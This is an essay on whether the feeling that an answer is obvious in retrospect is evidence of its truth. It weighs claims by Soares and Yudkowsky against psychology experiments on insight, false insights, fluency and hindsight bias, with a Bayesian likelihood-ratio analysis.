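# Does a Conceptual Problem Count as Solved Once the Answer Looks Obvious in Retrospect?

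## What the feeling is said to show, and how to measure its worth

Obviousness in retrospect is the impression, after accepting an answer, that it is plainly right and could hardly have been otherwise. People report it about all sorts of problems, but it matters most for conceptual ones, which are about how to think of something, because more data or calculation alone would not settle them. For example, a microphone can measure how loudly a tree falls in an empty forest, but whether the tree "makes a sound" when nobody hears it is a conceptual problem. Psychologists study parts of the impression under the names of insight, fluency and hindsight bias, and philosophers study it as the sense of understanding. It also comes up in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, where researchers must sometimes judge an idea before anyone can test it.

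### What Soares and Yudkowsky claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on alignment. In its 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares, then its executive director, described the institute's aim as "deconfusion", which means enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, Soares recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused, having learned concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians had worked out. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If eight new items are added to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the enlarged collection still pairs off with the original, because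 the new items can take the numbers 0 to 7 while every old number moves up eight places. Subtraction has no single answer for infinite sizes, so the step that gave 8 = 0 fails. A student can learn all this without being nearly as good a mathematician as Cantor, and afterwards it hardly seems worth mentioning.

The remark about obviousness comes from a footnote in which Soares complains that AI has no venue for publishing results of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", partly because Y "usually sounds obviously true once stated" and so does not look like an achievement. One such result is logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Soares does not argue that Y must be true because it sounds true, but a reader who accepts the footnote will expect good conceptual work to look trivial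 afterwards, and could easily come to treat looking trivial as a mark of good work. This inference is tempting because, as Soares concedes in the same update, outsiders must for now recognise MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Infinity and the other historical successes on Soares's list were supported by proofs or experiments.

Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, had made the stronger claim that really dissolving a question produces "an unmistakable feeling", with no lingering question or vague dissatisfaction. His example in *Dissolving the Question* (2008) is whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard it, and still argue about the answer. Yudkowsky explains this with a simple neural network whose outer units stand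 for observable things, such as vibrations and hearing, and whose central unit stands for the category "sound". Once every outer unit is fixed, there is nothing left to find out, but the central unit may still be undecided, and from the inside that feels like an open question. According to Yudkowsky, a person dissolves the question by seeing how this feeling arises, and then stops asking.

He then adds a qualification that people who repeat the claim can easily leave out. Those who are done will know it, but "the reverse implication does not hold", so a person may feel done and be wrong. For example, he sets his readers the problem of free will as an exercise, and says that a crushing refutation can be so satisfying that the refuter doesn't notice he has failed to explain why people believe in free will at all. Yudkowsky therefore also demands a step-by-step account of how the mind produces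 the intuition, in pieces that are not themselves confusing. Psychologists could in principle test such an account, but he describes the network in his essay as a metaphor, so readers still have to judge whether it seems to explain the matter.

The essay depends on a distinction between solving a question, which means answering it as asked, and dissolving it, which means showing that it rests on a confusion. In a companion piece, *Wrong Questions* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasts two questions that nobody can answer. One is what went through Queen Elizabeth I's mind when she woke on her fortieth birthday. Anyone can imagine possible answers, but the evidence is gone. The other is why anything exists, and here he cannot picture a state of the world that would count as an answer. He takes this as a sign that the question is faulty, and predicts that "the question will go away" once somebody understands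 the habit of thought behind it. He admits that he does not understand it yet, and bases his confidence on his experience with other questions of this kind.

The distinction between solving and dissolving a question affects how much we have to rely on the feeling. A solution leaves a statement whose consequences other people can look for and test. When a question is dissolved, there is no such statement to test, and the most immediate sign that the question has gone is that it no longer bothers people. But it might also stop bothering them because they have grown tired of it or learned a way of talking in which it cannot come up.

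### Three impressions under one phrase

People who say "It seems obvious now" can mean at least three things: that they had a sudden experience when they solved the problem, that they later found the idea easy to think about, or that they think they could have seen the answer coming.

The insight experience, or "Aha!" moment, has several components. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, had 70 people work out how magic tricks were done and rate each solution for suddenness, certainty, surprise, pleasure, relief and drive. Of these, only certainty directly concerns whether the answer is right. The study also confirmed that people can have false insights, which are insight experiences that accompany wrong answers.

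People may feel an "Aha!" when they solve a problem without having suddenly reorganised it. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, had three minutes to find a solution, and then rated how much it had felt like an "Aha!" moment. If the feeling marks a reorganisation, it should be strongest in people who started in the wrong direction and recovered, but the highest ratings came from people whose first move was correct. Wiley and Miller conclude that solvers infer the "Aha!" from cues such as pleasure and ease, much as people use similar cues to judge whether they will remember something tomorrow. They acknowledge that some students may have reorganised the problem before writing anything down, which the method would miss.

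The second impression is ease, which psychologists call fluency. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik et al., 2024) defines it as the ease or speed with which the mind processes information, and how coherent that information seems. People use fluency as a cue for other judgments, such as whether a statement is true. It lasts beyond the moment of solution, and people can feel it without having solved anything. Someone who has taught a theory for twenty years will find it easy to think with, and so will the students who learned it in a week.

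Moroshkina's team found that insight and a sense of ease are closely linked. They gave 160 Russian speakers picture-and-word puzzles such as "KNOW LEDGE", whose solution is "knowledge gap". Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty from 1 to 7 after five seconds and again once they had the answer. For correct solutions, the stronger the "Aha!", the more the difficulty rating fell. The same relation appeared, much more weakly, when participants had offered no answer and were shown the right one. It did not appear when they had first given a wrong answer. These correlations don't establish which impression produces the other. The instructions had also told participants that an "Aha!" answer comes suddenly and "seems obvious", so the ratings did not separate insight from ease.

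The third impression is a judgment about the past. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes how Blank and colleagues divide it into three parts that can occur separately. People misremember what they predicted, come to think the outcome was bound to happen, and come to think they knew it all along. For example, a reader may finish a detective novel convinced that it had to be the gardener, and still admit to having suspected the wife. Conceptual answers can lead people to think both that the answer was inevitable and that they knew it all along, and also to judge whoever missed it more harshly. Soares lists remarks from conversations about AI risk around 1998 that now sound confused, such as the suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous machine.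 They would sound confused to someone who has since adopted a different way of thinking, whether or not the newer way is correct.

The two claims concern different parts of this bundle. The footnote in the MIRI update is about how a finished statement strikes people, most of whom did not discover it, so it mainly concerns ease and foreseeability. Yudkowsky describes a lasting change in the person who solves the problem. An experiment on sudden solutions to puzzles is therefore fairly directly relevant to Yudkowsky's claim but only loosely relevant to the footnote.

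### The likelihood ratio

A sign is evidence for a claim if it appears more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio says how much more often. It fits into a rule that Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives in one line: the prior odds times the likelihood ratio yield the posterior odds. Applied to an answer that feels obvious, the rule reads:

P(true | feeling) / P(false | feeling) = (P(true) / P(false)) × (P(feeling | true) / P(feeling | false))

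The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the answer is true given that it feels obvious. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 3. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that a patient who tests positive is sick, so most patients who test positive are healthy even though the test detects 90% of the sick.

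Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of proposed answers to old conceptual problems are true, and that 90% of the true ones feel obvious. Out of 100 proposed answers, 10 are true, and 9 of those feel obvious. If 60% of the 90 false ones also feel obvious, that adds 54, so an answer that feels obvious has a 9 in 63 chance of being true, or about 14%. If only 10% of the false ones feel obvious, that adds 9, and the chance is 9 in 18, or 50%.

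| False answers that feel obvious | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an obvious-feeling answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 91% |

The results in the table depend on the first column, the share of false answers that feel obvious, and neither author gives a figure for it. Soares's "usually" and Yudkowsky's "you'll know" both concern how often true answers feel obvious. Raising that rate to 100% makes little difference. If 60% of false answers also felt obvious, the chance that an obvious-feeling answer is true would rise from 14% to 16%. Yudkowsky's qualification implies that some false answers feel obvious, which is compatible with every row of the table.

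His rule works better as a warning when the feeling is absent. The absence counts against an answer, but only if true answers nearly always bring the feeling. On the figures above, where the feeling accompanies 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones, an answer that leaves its author dissatisfied drops from a 10% chance of being true to less than 3%. Yudkowsky mostly uses the idea this way in *Dissolving the Question*, where he treats a trace of dissatisfaction as a sign that the work is unfinished.

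The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and traced it in part to overconfidence and hindsight bias. If he is right, some good explanations lack the feeling and some bad ones have it, but this doesn't establish either rate. Nie (2024) writes in *The dark side of clarity* that the literature has concentrated on favourable cases, in which a person may have some initial justification for believing something because it seems clear. That view requires a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, so one can accept it and still think the feeling is nearly worthless for a problem with many rival answers.

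The missing rate is hard to estimate because it depends on which false answers one counts. Hardly any false statement picked at random seems obvious, but the relevant ones are false answers that an informed person reached after real work. An author who finds such an answer unsatisfying tends to keep looking rather than publish it. True and false published solutions to conceptual problems may therefore feel equally finished to the people who wrote them, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1 for exactly the answers that readers have to judge.

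The feeling also affects how long people go on checking. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity* (2021), argues that people treat a sense of clarity as the signal that they have looked into a matter enough. In the puzzle study by Moroshkina and colleagues, for example, participants compared their answers with the correct ones on the screen, and in 269 trials they marked a wrong answer as right. The average "Aha!" rating for those answers was 3.29 out of 7, against 2.44 for the wrong answers they recognised as wrong. This is a correlation in a minor part of the data, but if it holds more widely, people are slowest to give up the false answers that feel best.

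### Where nobody can check the answer

An external check is a test whose result does not depend on how convincing the answer feels, such as an experiment, a proof check, or a counterexample. Where such checks are easy to run, the feeling hardly matters. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds of domain by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, people judge work by a single measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was a good one and what its result means, but data continue to constrain the answers. Carlsmith puts mathematics here too, because the methods for checking a proof are strong. In "conceptual research", neither data nor proof can settle the matter, so people have to judge the work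 by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples.

Research is called conceptual because of how it is evaluated, regardless of how deep the thinking was. Einstein's work on relativity changed the concepts of space and time, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that others could test. Timing also matters. A forecast about the next century has a true answer, but that answer is not available to people who must act on the forecast today.

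Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, because researchers train a model, alter something, and measure what it does. Carlsmith's examples of work that doesn't meet the standard include methods for supervising AI that people proposed before they could try them, attempts to define agency, arguments about which dangers to expect, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They also include the 2016 work on logical induction. A mathematician can check its theorems, but whether its definitions capture sensible reasoning under uncertainty is a matter of judgment, and that was the part MIRI cared about. Some topics have become testable, as older speculation about deceptive behaviour did when AI systems became capable enough for experiments. But a developer deciding whether to build or release a system cannot always wait until experiments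 are possible, and may not get a second attempt if a safety argument is wrong.

People in the field disagree about how much of this untestable work alignment needs. Carlsmith has met some who think nothing else matters and some who think it is irrelevant. He thinks that getting all the way to safe superintelligence probably requires more of it, but that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans may not require major advances of this kind. Even then, somebody has to judge from the experimental evidence how risky the system is, which Carlsmith regards as partly conceptual work.

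Carlsmith rates the human record in conceptual research as fairly weak, chiefly because disagreement is so widespread and persistent. Such disagreement gives some evidence about the missing rate. If five schools hold five incompatible answers and each finds its own obvious, at least four false answers carry the feeling, and the feeling cannot help an outsider choose among them. But the disagreement doesn't show how many false answers never felt right to anyone, or which of the five is true. Finding that out requires problems whose answers are known independently of how they feel, and the simplest of these are puzzles that an experimenter has set.

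## Puzzle experiments in which sudden solutions are usually right

In a typical experiment, a student sees the words "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and has about 15 seconds to find a fourth word that combines with each of them. The answer is "apple". Psychologists call this a compound remote associates problem, and they use it because people sometimes find the answer suddenly and sometimes by trying one candidate after another. Other experiments use anagrams, rebus puzzles like "KNOW LEDGE", or degraded pictures in which people try to recognise an object. Solvers press a button when they have an answer, say what it is, and then report whether it came suddenly (insight) or step by step (analysis). They are not told the right answer, so their report cannot be a reaction to learning that they were right.

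Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, found that insight answers were right more often than analytic ones in all four of their experiments. Thirty-eight people attempted 120 word triples, 51 attempted 180 anagrams and 110 attempted 88 rebus puzzles. The fourth experiment used degraded pictures. Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, list the accuracy rates for the first three experiments. The rates for the pictures come from a Drexel University press release, Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*.

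| Puzzle | Insight answers that were right | Analytic answers that were right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word triples | 94% | 78% | 4.4 |
| Anagrams | 98% | 92% | 4.3 |
| Rebus puzzles | 79% | 63% | 2.2 |
| Degraded pictures | 78% | 42% | 4.9 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of being right under the two labels. For the pictures, sudden solutions were right 78 times for every 22 times they were wrong, which gives odds of about 3.5. Analytic solutions were right 42 times for every 58 times they were wrong, which gives odds of about 0.72, so the ratio is 4.9. The measure is useful for the anagrams, where people got nearly everything right and the six-point gap looks small, although wrong answers were four times as common among the analytic solutions.

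An odds ratio is always larger than the likelihood ratio, because it compares sudden answers with analytic ones instead of with all answers. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often people use each label. If the picture solvers called half of their answers insights, 60% of all their answers would be right, which is odds of 1.5. Learning that an answer came suddenly would raise the odds to 3.5, so the likelihood ratio would be about 2.4. If only one proposed answer in ten were true, as in the earlier example about old conceptual problems, that ratio would raise the chance from 10% to 21%. The picture solvers reached 78% largely because most of their answers were right, whether or not they came suddenly.

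### How widely the result holds

Other teams have found the same pattern many times. Strickland and colleagues list eleven results from eight papers, including three of Salvi's experiments, and in every one insight answers were right more often than other answers, by 6 to 60 percentage points. But they compiled the list to show where researchers had found the effect, so it is a poor guide to how often others looked for it and found nothing.

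Sudden answers can be right more often than analytic ones and still be mostly wrong. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave more than 400 people three kinds of word problem. On compound remote associates, 63% of insight answers were right, against 38% of analytic ones. On a related task called TriBond, 38% of insight answers and 19% of analytic ones were right. The odds ratio was just under 3 for both tasks, but most insight answers on TriBond were wrong.

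Magic tricks are somewhat closer to conceptual problems, because a wrong explanation can seem to account for everything the viewer saw. In one trick, a magician takes a ball from under a cup, makes it vanish, and then makes it reappear under the cup. The magician uses two identical balls. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) describes how a viewer may realize this all at once, or may start by noticing that the first ball never went into the magician's hand. Of the explanations that the study's 51 viewers called insights, 57% were right, compared with 37% of the rest. Viewers used the insight label in 29% of trials, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

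Right and wrong solutions feel somewhat different. In Danek and Wiley's magic-trick study, right solutions came faster and brought a stronger "Aha!", with higher ratings for pleasure, suddenness and certainty. Relief was more typical of right solutions and surprise of wrong ones. But these are differences in degree. Wrong solutions also felt pleasant, sudden and certain, so someone with only one answer to judge would find it hard to tell whether the feeling was the stronger or the weaker kind.

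Danek and Wiley also cite an early experiment by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe, who asked people to rate repeatedly how close they felt to a solution. A sudden jump in these ratings came before 76% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

### Matchsticks and coins

Most of these studies used words, so Strickland and colleagues tried spatial puzzles. Participants had to correct a false sum in Roman numerals by moving a single matchstick. For example, changing the first V in VI = VI + V to an X gives XI = VI + V. Among 46 people who received no hint, 76% of the answers with an "Aha!" were right, compared with 59% of those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, so Strickland and colleagues report no effect without a hint. But the gap is about as wide as the one Salvi's team found for rebus puzzles, and with so few people and only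 six puzzles, the result is better described as inconclusive.

The experimenters gave another 55 people the hint that a V can be turned into an X, and vice versa. On puzzles that needed this step, people were about as accurate with an "Aha!" (94% right) as without one (96%). On the other puzzles, they were still far more accurate with an "Aha!" (88%) than without one (52%). Perhaps people who already knew the key step could apply it and reach the right answer without an "Aha!". Strickland and colleagues also note that scores this high left little room for a difference to appear.

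Wiley and Miller had a much larger sample, and found that right answers brought higher "Aha!" ratings on all four of their spatial puzzles. On a puzzle about turning a triangle of coins upside down, ratings averaged 3.60 out of 5 for right answers and 2.25 for wrong ones. The gaps were smaller on two matchstick puzzles, at 3.24 against 2.76 and 2.52 against 2.11. On those two, students who started with a wrong move and then found the right answer felt no more of an "Aha!" than students who ended up wrong. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's claim, which is about people who begin confused and work their way out. Such students did feel more of an "Aha!" on the coin puzzle and on a similar one with a matchstick fish, but very few students recovered from a wrong start on either.

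### Why sudden answers are right more often

Salvi and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that insight depends on unconscious processing, which produces either a finished answer or nothing. Conscious analysis can be cut short, and a person who runs out of time may offer whatever they have so far. People who rely on insight should therefore tend to miss the deadline, while people who rely on analysis should tend to give wrong answers, and the experiments found both patterns. Otto reports that 34% of the answers given to the linguistic puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and that most of the late errors were analytic.

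*Aha! Under Pressure* (Stuyck, Cleeremans and Van den Bussche, 2022) provides some support for the unconscious part. In the study, 105 students tried to solve word triples, some while remembering two or four digits. As the memory task got harder, analytic solutions became rarer and slower, while insight solutions were mostly unaffected. Insight solutions were again more often right. The result suggests that sudden solutions do not rely on the limited memory that deliberate reasoning needs, although this lack of effort does not by itself make them accurate.

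Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *Intuitive Insight*, found that people often solve these puzzles by thinking fast. In two experiments, each with 100 people, participants first answered within six or eight seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then reconsidered with no time limit. About half of the first answers and about two thirds of the final answers were right. When the final answer was right, people had already given it the first time in more than 70% of cases on average, but in only about a third of cases for the hardest puzzles. People did best on the first attempt when the solution was close in meaning to the three clues, as "fire" is to "extinguisher", "truck" and "camp". This fits the idea that quick associations in memory produce the answer, and suggests that such associations help less as problems get harder.

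Another explanation of the deadline data gives insight less credit. People who guess in the last second know that they are guessing and are unlikely to call the result an insight, so the guess counts as analysis. This lowers the score for analysis even if careful analysis is just as reliable as insight. Salvi's team agree that some analytic answers are guesses, but it is unclear how much of the gap would remain without them. Strickland and colleagues suspect that guesses can inflate the effect considerably, and point out that their own participants were free to leave a puzzle blank. If guesses explain most of the gap, we can learn little from the experiments about conceptual problems, where people usually choose between several answers they have thought about for a long time.

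A third possibility is that people call an answer an insight because they are confident in it. The instructions in many of these experiments encourage this. Strickland's participants, for instance, read that an "Aha!" is marked by "suddenness and obviousness" and that they would be fairly confident in the answer without having to check it. Confident answers to word puzzles are often right, so the label would predict accuracy even if sudden solutions were not special. Stuyck and colleagues raise this worry and reply that reports of insight go along with distinct brain activity, a faster heart rate, wider pupils, and a stronger squeeze on a hand grip. Those measurements show that people are reporting something real, but a rush of confidence might well have the same bodily effects.

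Wiley and Miller gave their students no definition of an "Aha!" moment and still found higher ratings for right answers, so the wording of the instructions cannot fully explain this pattern. But as they argue, people may infer the feeling from how easy or pleasant it was to find an answer. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with self-reports. People report getting stuck less often than their behaviour indicates, so they may not know very well how they solved a puzzle.

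The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes, but they have different implications outside the laboratory. If unconscious processing keeps unfinished answers out of awareness, sudden solutions might deserve some trust on new kinds of problem. If the label mostly reflects confidence, it is only as reliable as people's confidence on the problem in question.

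### Ideas that nobody can mark right or wrong

To study problems with no single right answer, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Participants noted whether each idea had come with an "Aha!" and rated its creativity from 1 to 7, then again six months later. The writers rated their "Aha!" ideas highly at first but lower six months later, while the physicists' ratings of their "Aha!" ideas held steady or rose.

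McGuinness and colleagues interpret this as a difference between problems with one solution and problems with many. In a second study, they gave the same people both kinds of task. *The Aha! Glow* reports that on word triples, each additional unit of insight intensity went with 1.92 times the odds of being right. On the creative task, stronger insight also went with better ideas, but it raised people's ratings of their own ideas much more than objective ratings. The researchers call this inflation the "Aha! glow" and suggest it may be useful because it keeps people working on an idea when nobody is there to encourage them.

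Of the people in these studies, the physicists come closest to working on deep problems, and their results look encouraging. But people rated their own ideas the second time, and the rating measured creativity. A physicist could still admire a false idea after six months. The writers were also about fifteen years older on average, so the two groups differed in more than the kind of problem they worked on.

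### From word puzzles to conceptual problems

The feeling should be less reliable for conceptual problems than for these puzzles, partly because a solver can recognise the answer to a puzzle on sight. It takes a second to check "apple" against "crab", "pine" and "sauce". Beucler and De Neys found that people were less confident in their wrong answers even when they had to respond quickly, and attributed this to wrong words not fitting all three clues. This suggests that part of the confidence comes from a rapid check. Someone who thinks they have dissolved the problem of free will has no such list of clues, and has to judge whether the explanation is satisfying, which relies on the same feeling.

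Experimenters also choose puzzles with few tempting wrong answers. Beucler and De Neys, for example, tested 54 word triples on 50 people and kept 24, partly to avoid items that drew alternative answers. This helps with scoring, but it also removes cases where many people would feel sure of the same mistake. Old conceptual problems, by contrast, are still open partly because several rival answers attract people, so the share of false answers that feel right is likely to be higher for them than for any of the puzzles.

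Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?* cautions that Salvi's results may not apply to complex problems that take months or years, and quotes Metcalfe's remark that a problem may have no perfect solution. Over several years, a researcher may have dozens of insights about the same question and abandon nearly all of them, but people remember the one that survived. Salvi also told Otto that the common faith in insight could come from a tendency to "neglect insights that did not work". Laboratory researchers avoid this bias by counting every answer, which historians of great discoveries rarely do.

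Unconscious processing is also limited to what a person already believes. McGuinness and colleagues describe a theory called the "Eureka Heuristic", in which the mind tests a possible solution against stored knowledge before the "Aha!" arrives. For "apple", that knowledge is ordinary vocabulary, which is sound. But a conceptual problem may be hard because something everyone takes for granted is false. A wrong answer that fits the false assumption could then pass the test and feel right. Experimenters can create the same situation deliberately by planting misleading material.

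## Experiments that produce the feeling without the truth

### Planting a wrong answer

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, used anagrams to lead people to the wrong solution. They had 150 psychology students memorise ten words on one theme, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve four anagrams. Three were scrambled versions of a word from the list, a new word on the same theme, and a random word. For the fourth, the experimenters arranged the letters of "endanger" to look like "gardener", which is only one letter different and which the list had brought to mind. After each answer, the students reported whether they had felt an "Aha!" and how strong it was.

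Participants had an "Aha!" with a wrong answer on 37% of trials with the traps, compared with 7% to 9% with the other anagrams. The effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was between 1.5 and 1.7. By convention, 0.8 is large.

These results give a rough estimate, at least for anagrams, of how often a false answer brings the feeling, which is the rate that was missing from the likelihood ratio. The experiment had two versions with different words. Students who failed to solve a random anagram still felt an "Aha!" about 14% of the time in one version and 17% in the other. When they failed on a trap, they felt it 48% and 41% of the time. If 90% of right answers brought the feeling, as in the earlier illustration, the likelihood ratio would be about 6 for random anagrams and about 2 for traps.

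In the version with harder traps, students solved just 4% of the trap problems and had false insights on 39%, so fewer than one in ten of their insights can have been right. On Salvi's word triples, nearly all insights were right. The reliability of an "Aha!" therefore depends heavily on how tempting the wrong answers are.

A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the two parts of the trap separately and together. When the list and the arrangement of the letters both pointed to the wrong word, people had false insights on 24% of the traps. The rate was 12% when only the list did, 7% when only the arrangement did, and 9% when neither did. Neither part made a reliable difference by itself, so the increase in false insights required both an expectation and a problem that seemed to fit it.

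The students had good reason to expect words on the theme, since two of every four anagrams had such an answer. They could also have caught the mistake, because "gardener" needs two Rs where the anagram had one, and they had no time limit, although the experimenters encouraged them to work quickly. Many seem not to have checked the letters, perhaps because the answer already felt right.

False insights were slightly weaker than true ones, averaging 5.8 out of 10 against 6.1 in the first experiment (d = 0.22) and 5.4 against 6.1 in the second (d = 0.35). In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found that detailed warnings about false insights made them less common but did not eliminate them.

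### An "Aha!" borrowed from another problem

An "Aha!" can also make people more inclined to believe an unrelated claim. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) had 300 people judge factual statements after unscrambling a word in each. Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues give an example in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*: "Kangaroos keep growing until they die", with the first word scrambled as "kgraaoosn". Unscrambling it shows what the claim is about but gives no reason to believe it. People still rated statements, even false ones, as truer when they had solved the anagram. The effect was strongest when they also reported an "Aha!" (d = 0.63).

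The team then tested claims that are hard to prove either way, which are closer to conceptual problems. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), participants read sentences such as "Free will is a powerful ____" and had 15 seconds to unscramble "oinliusl". They then saw the full sentence, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and reported whether the anagram had given them an "Aha!". The 3,000 American participants were split into two samples of 1,500, including a comparison group that saw no anagrams. In the first sample, claims that came with an "Aha!" averaged 7.21 and the others 6.35 (d = 0.23). In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52 (d = 0.25). The gap was about as wide for solved anagrams alone, so having found the word does not seem to explain it.

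A weakness of this first experiment is that the researchers could decide who saw an anagram but not who felt an "Aha!", and participants reported the feeling only after judging the claim. Someone who agreed that free will is an illusion might have been more willing to say that the anagram had produced an "Aha!".

A second experiment, with 1,564 recruits, partly addresses the possibility that agreeing with a claim made people report an "Aha!". Some people solved the anagram as part of the sentence, as before, while others solved it by itself and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. Without the delay, claims with an "Aha!" averaged 7.54 and the others 6.60 (d = 0.23). With the delay, the averages were 6.20 and 6.02 (d = 0.03), not a reliable difference. If agreement were causing the "Aha!" reports, the gap should have remained with the delay.

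Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the "Aha!" and the claim must coincide. But the experiment does not isolate timing, because for the delayed group the anagram also no longer completed the sentence. The group sizes add up to 559, although the analysis is said to include 676 people, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

An "Aha!" moved the ratings by less than one point on a twelve-point scale, which would rarely change a doubter's mind. And if the effect is gone after ten seconds, it cannot explain why an answer still seems obvious a week later. The effect matters more when someone first accepts an idea. For example, a researcher who has just seen how a difficult proof works might briefly accept the definitions it starts from too readily, even though the proof doesn't support them. Webb and colleagues imagine a charismatic speaker whose claims seem truer because the talk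 keeps giving the audience small moments of insight.

Some people may also have such moments more readily than others. Webb and colleagues mention two studies in which people with more schizotypal traits, which loosely resemble symptoms of schizophrenia, reported more "Aha!" moments on a creative task. The mathematician John Nash, who suffered from delusions, is an extreme case. Laukkonen and colleagues quote him explaining that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Nash apparently could not tell the two kinds of idea apart by how they came to him, though other mathematicians could check his theorems.

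### Making a statement easy to process

Ease is even simpler to produce, because repeating a statement is enough. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on how repetition affects belief in opinions, describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", in three sessions two weeks apart. In the later sessions, some statements were repeats and others were new. Participants rated the repeats as more valid than the new statements, whether or not the repeats were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

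*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, the team estimated an effect of 0.37 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. Earlier experiments had found the effect for rumours and opinions as well as trivia, and it persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate or already knew the relevant facts. It was less consistent for extremely implausible statements. Several experiments had reduced it by asking people to judge each statement's accuracy when they first saw it.

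The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Experimenters can also vary how easy something is to process without repeating it. Webb and colleagues describe a study by Topolinski and Reber, who showed people an anagram or a mathematical problem and then presented a solution after a shorter or longer wait. The sooner the solution appeared, the truer it seemed, although the wait had no bearing on whether it was correct. Students are often in a similar position, since a textbook may give the answer a few lines after the question, even for a problem that took decades to solve.

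Ye and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, in which repetition strengthens the connections between concepts in memory until the concepts form a more coherent network. This might apply especially well to conceptual theories, because people who have worked with a theory for years will have connected its ideas in many ways, which they could do even if the theory were false.

Relying on ease can be reasonable. In one experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, and repetition then made statements seem less true. This suggests that people normally treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned to, and in everyday life they may be right. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more strongly makes people more accurate when the source is credible but sometimes makes errors.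 This defence is weaker for disputed conceptual questions, because nobody has established which sources are credible. If a student hears the same solution from five members of one school, all five may be repeating the same argument.

### Finding out how little one can explain

People can also feel that they understand something without being able to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices, then tested them. Ylikoski (2009) describes the procedure in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale and rated their understanding of many devices and systems. They then explained in detail how some of these worked, and rated again how well they had understood them at the start. They gave another rating after answering questions that experts consider central,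 and a final one after reading an expert's explanation.

The ratings fell sharply across these steps, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was large for explanations of how things work but small for facts, procedures and narratives such as film plots, where people judged their own knowledge quite well. Answers to conceptual problems are mostly explanations, so they resemble the kind of knowledge that people misjudge most.

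The illusion probably extends beyond devices, given the causes Keil identifies. People who know what a car's brakes do may assume they also know how the brakes work. They seldom have to give a full explanation, so they rarely discover where theirs would fail. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru knows what sort of answer is needed, but someone explaining free will may have little idea what a complete explanation would look like.

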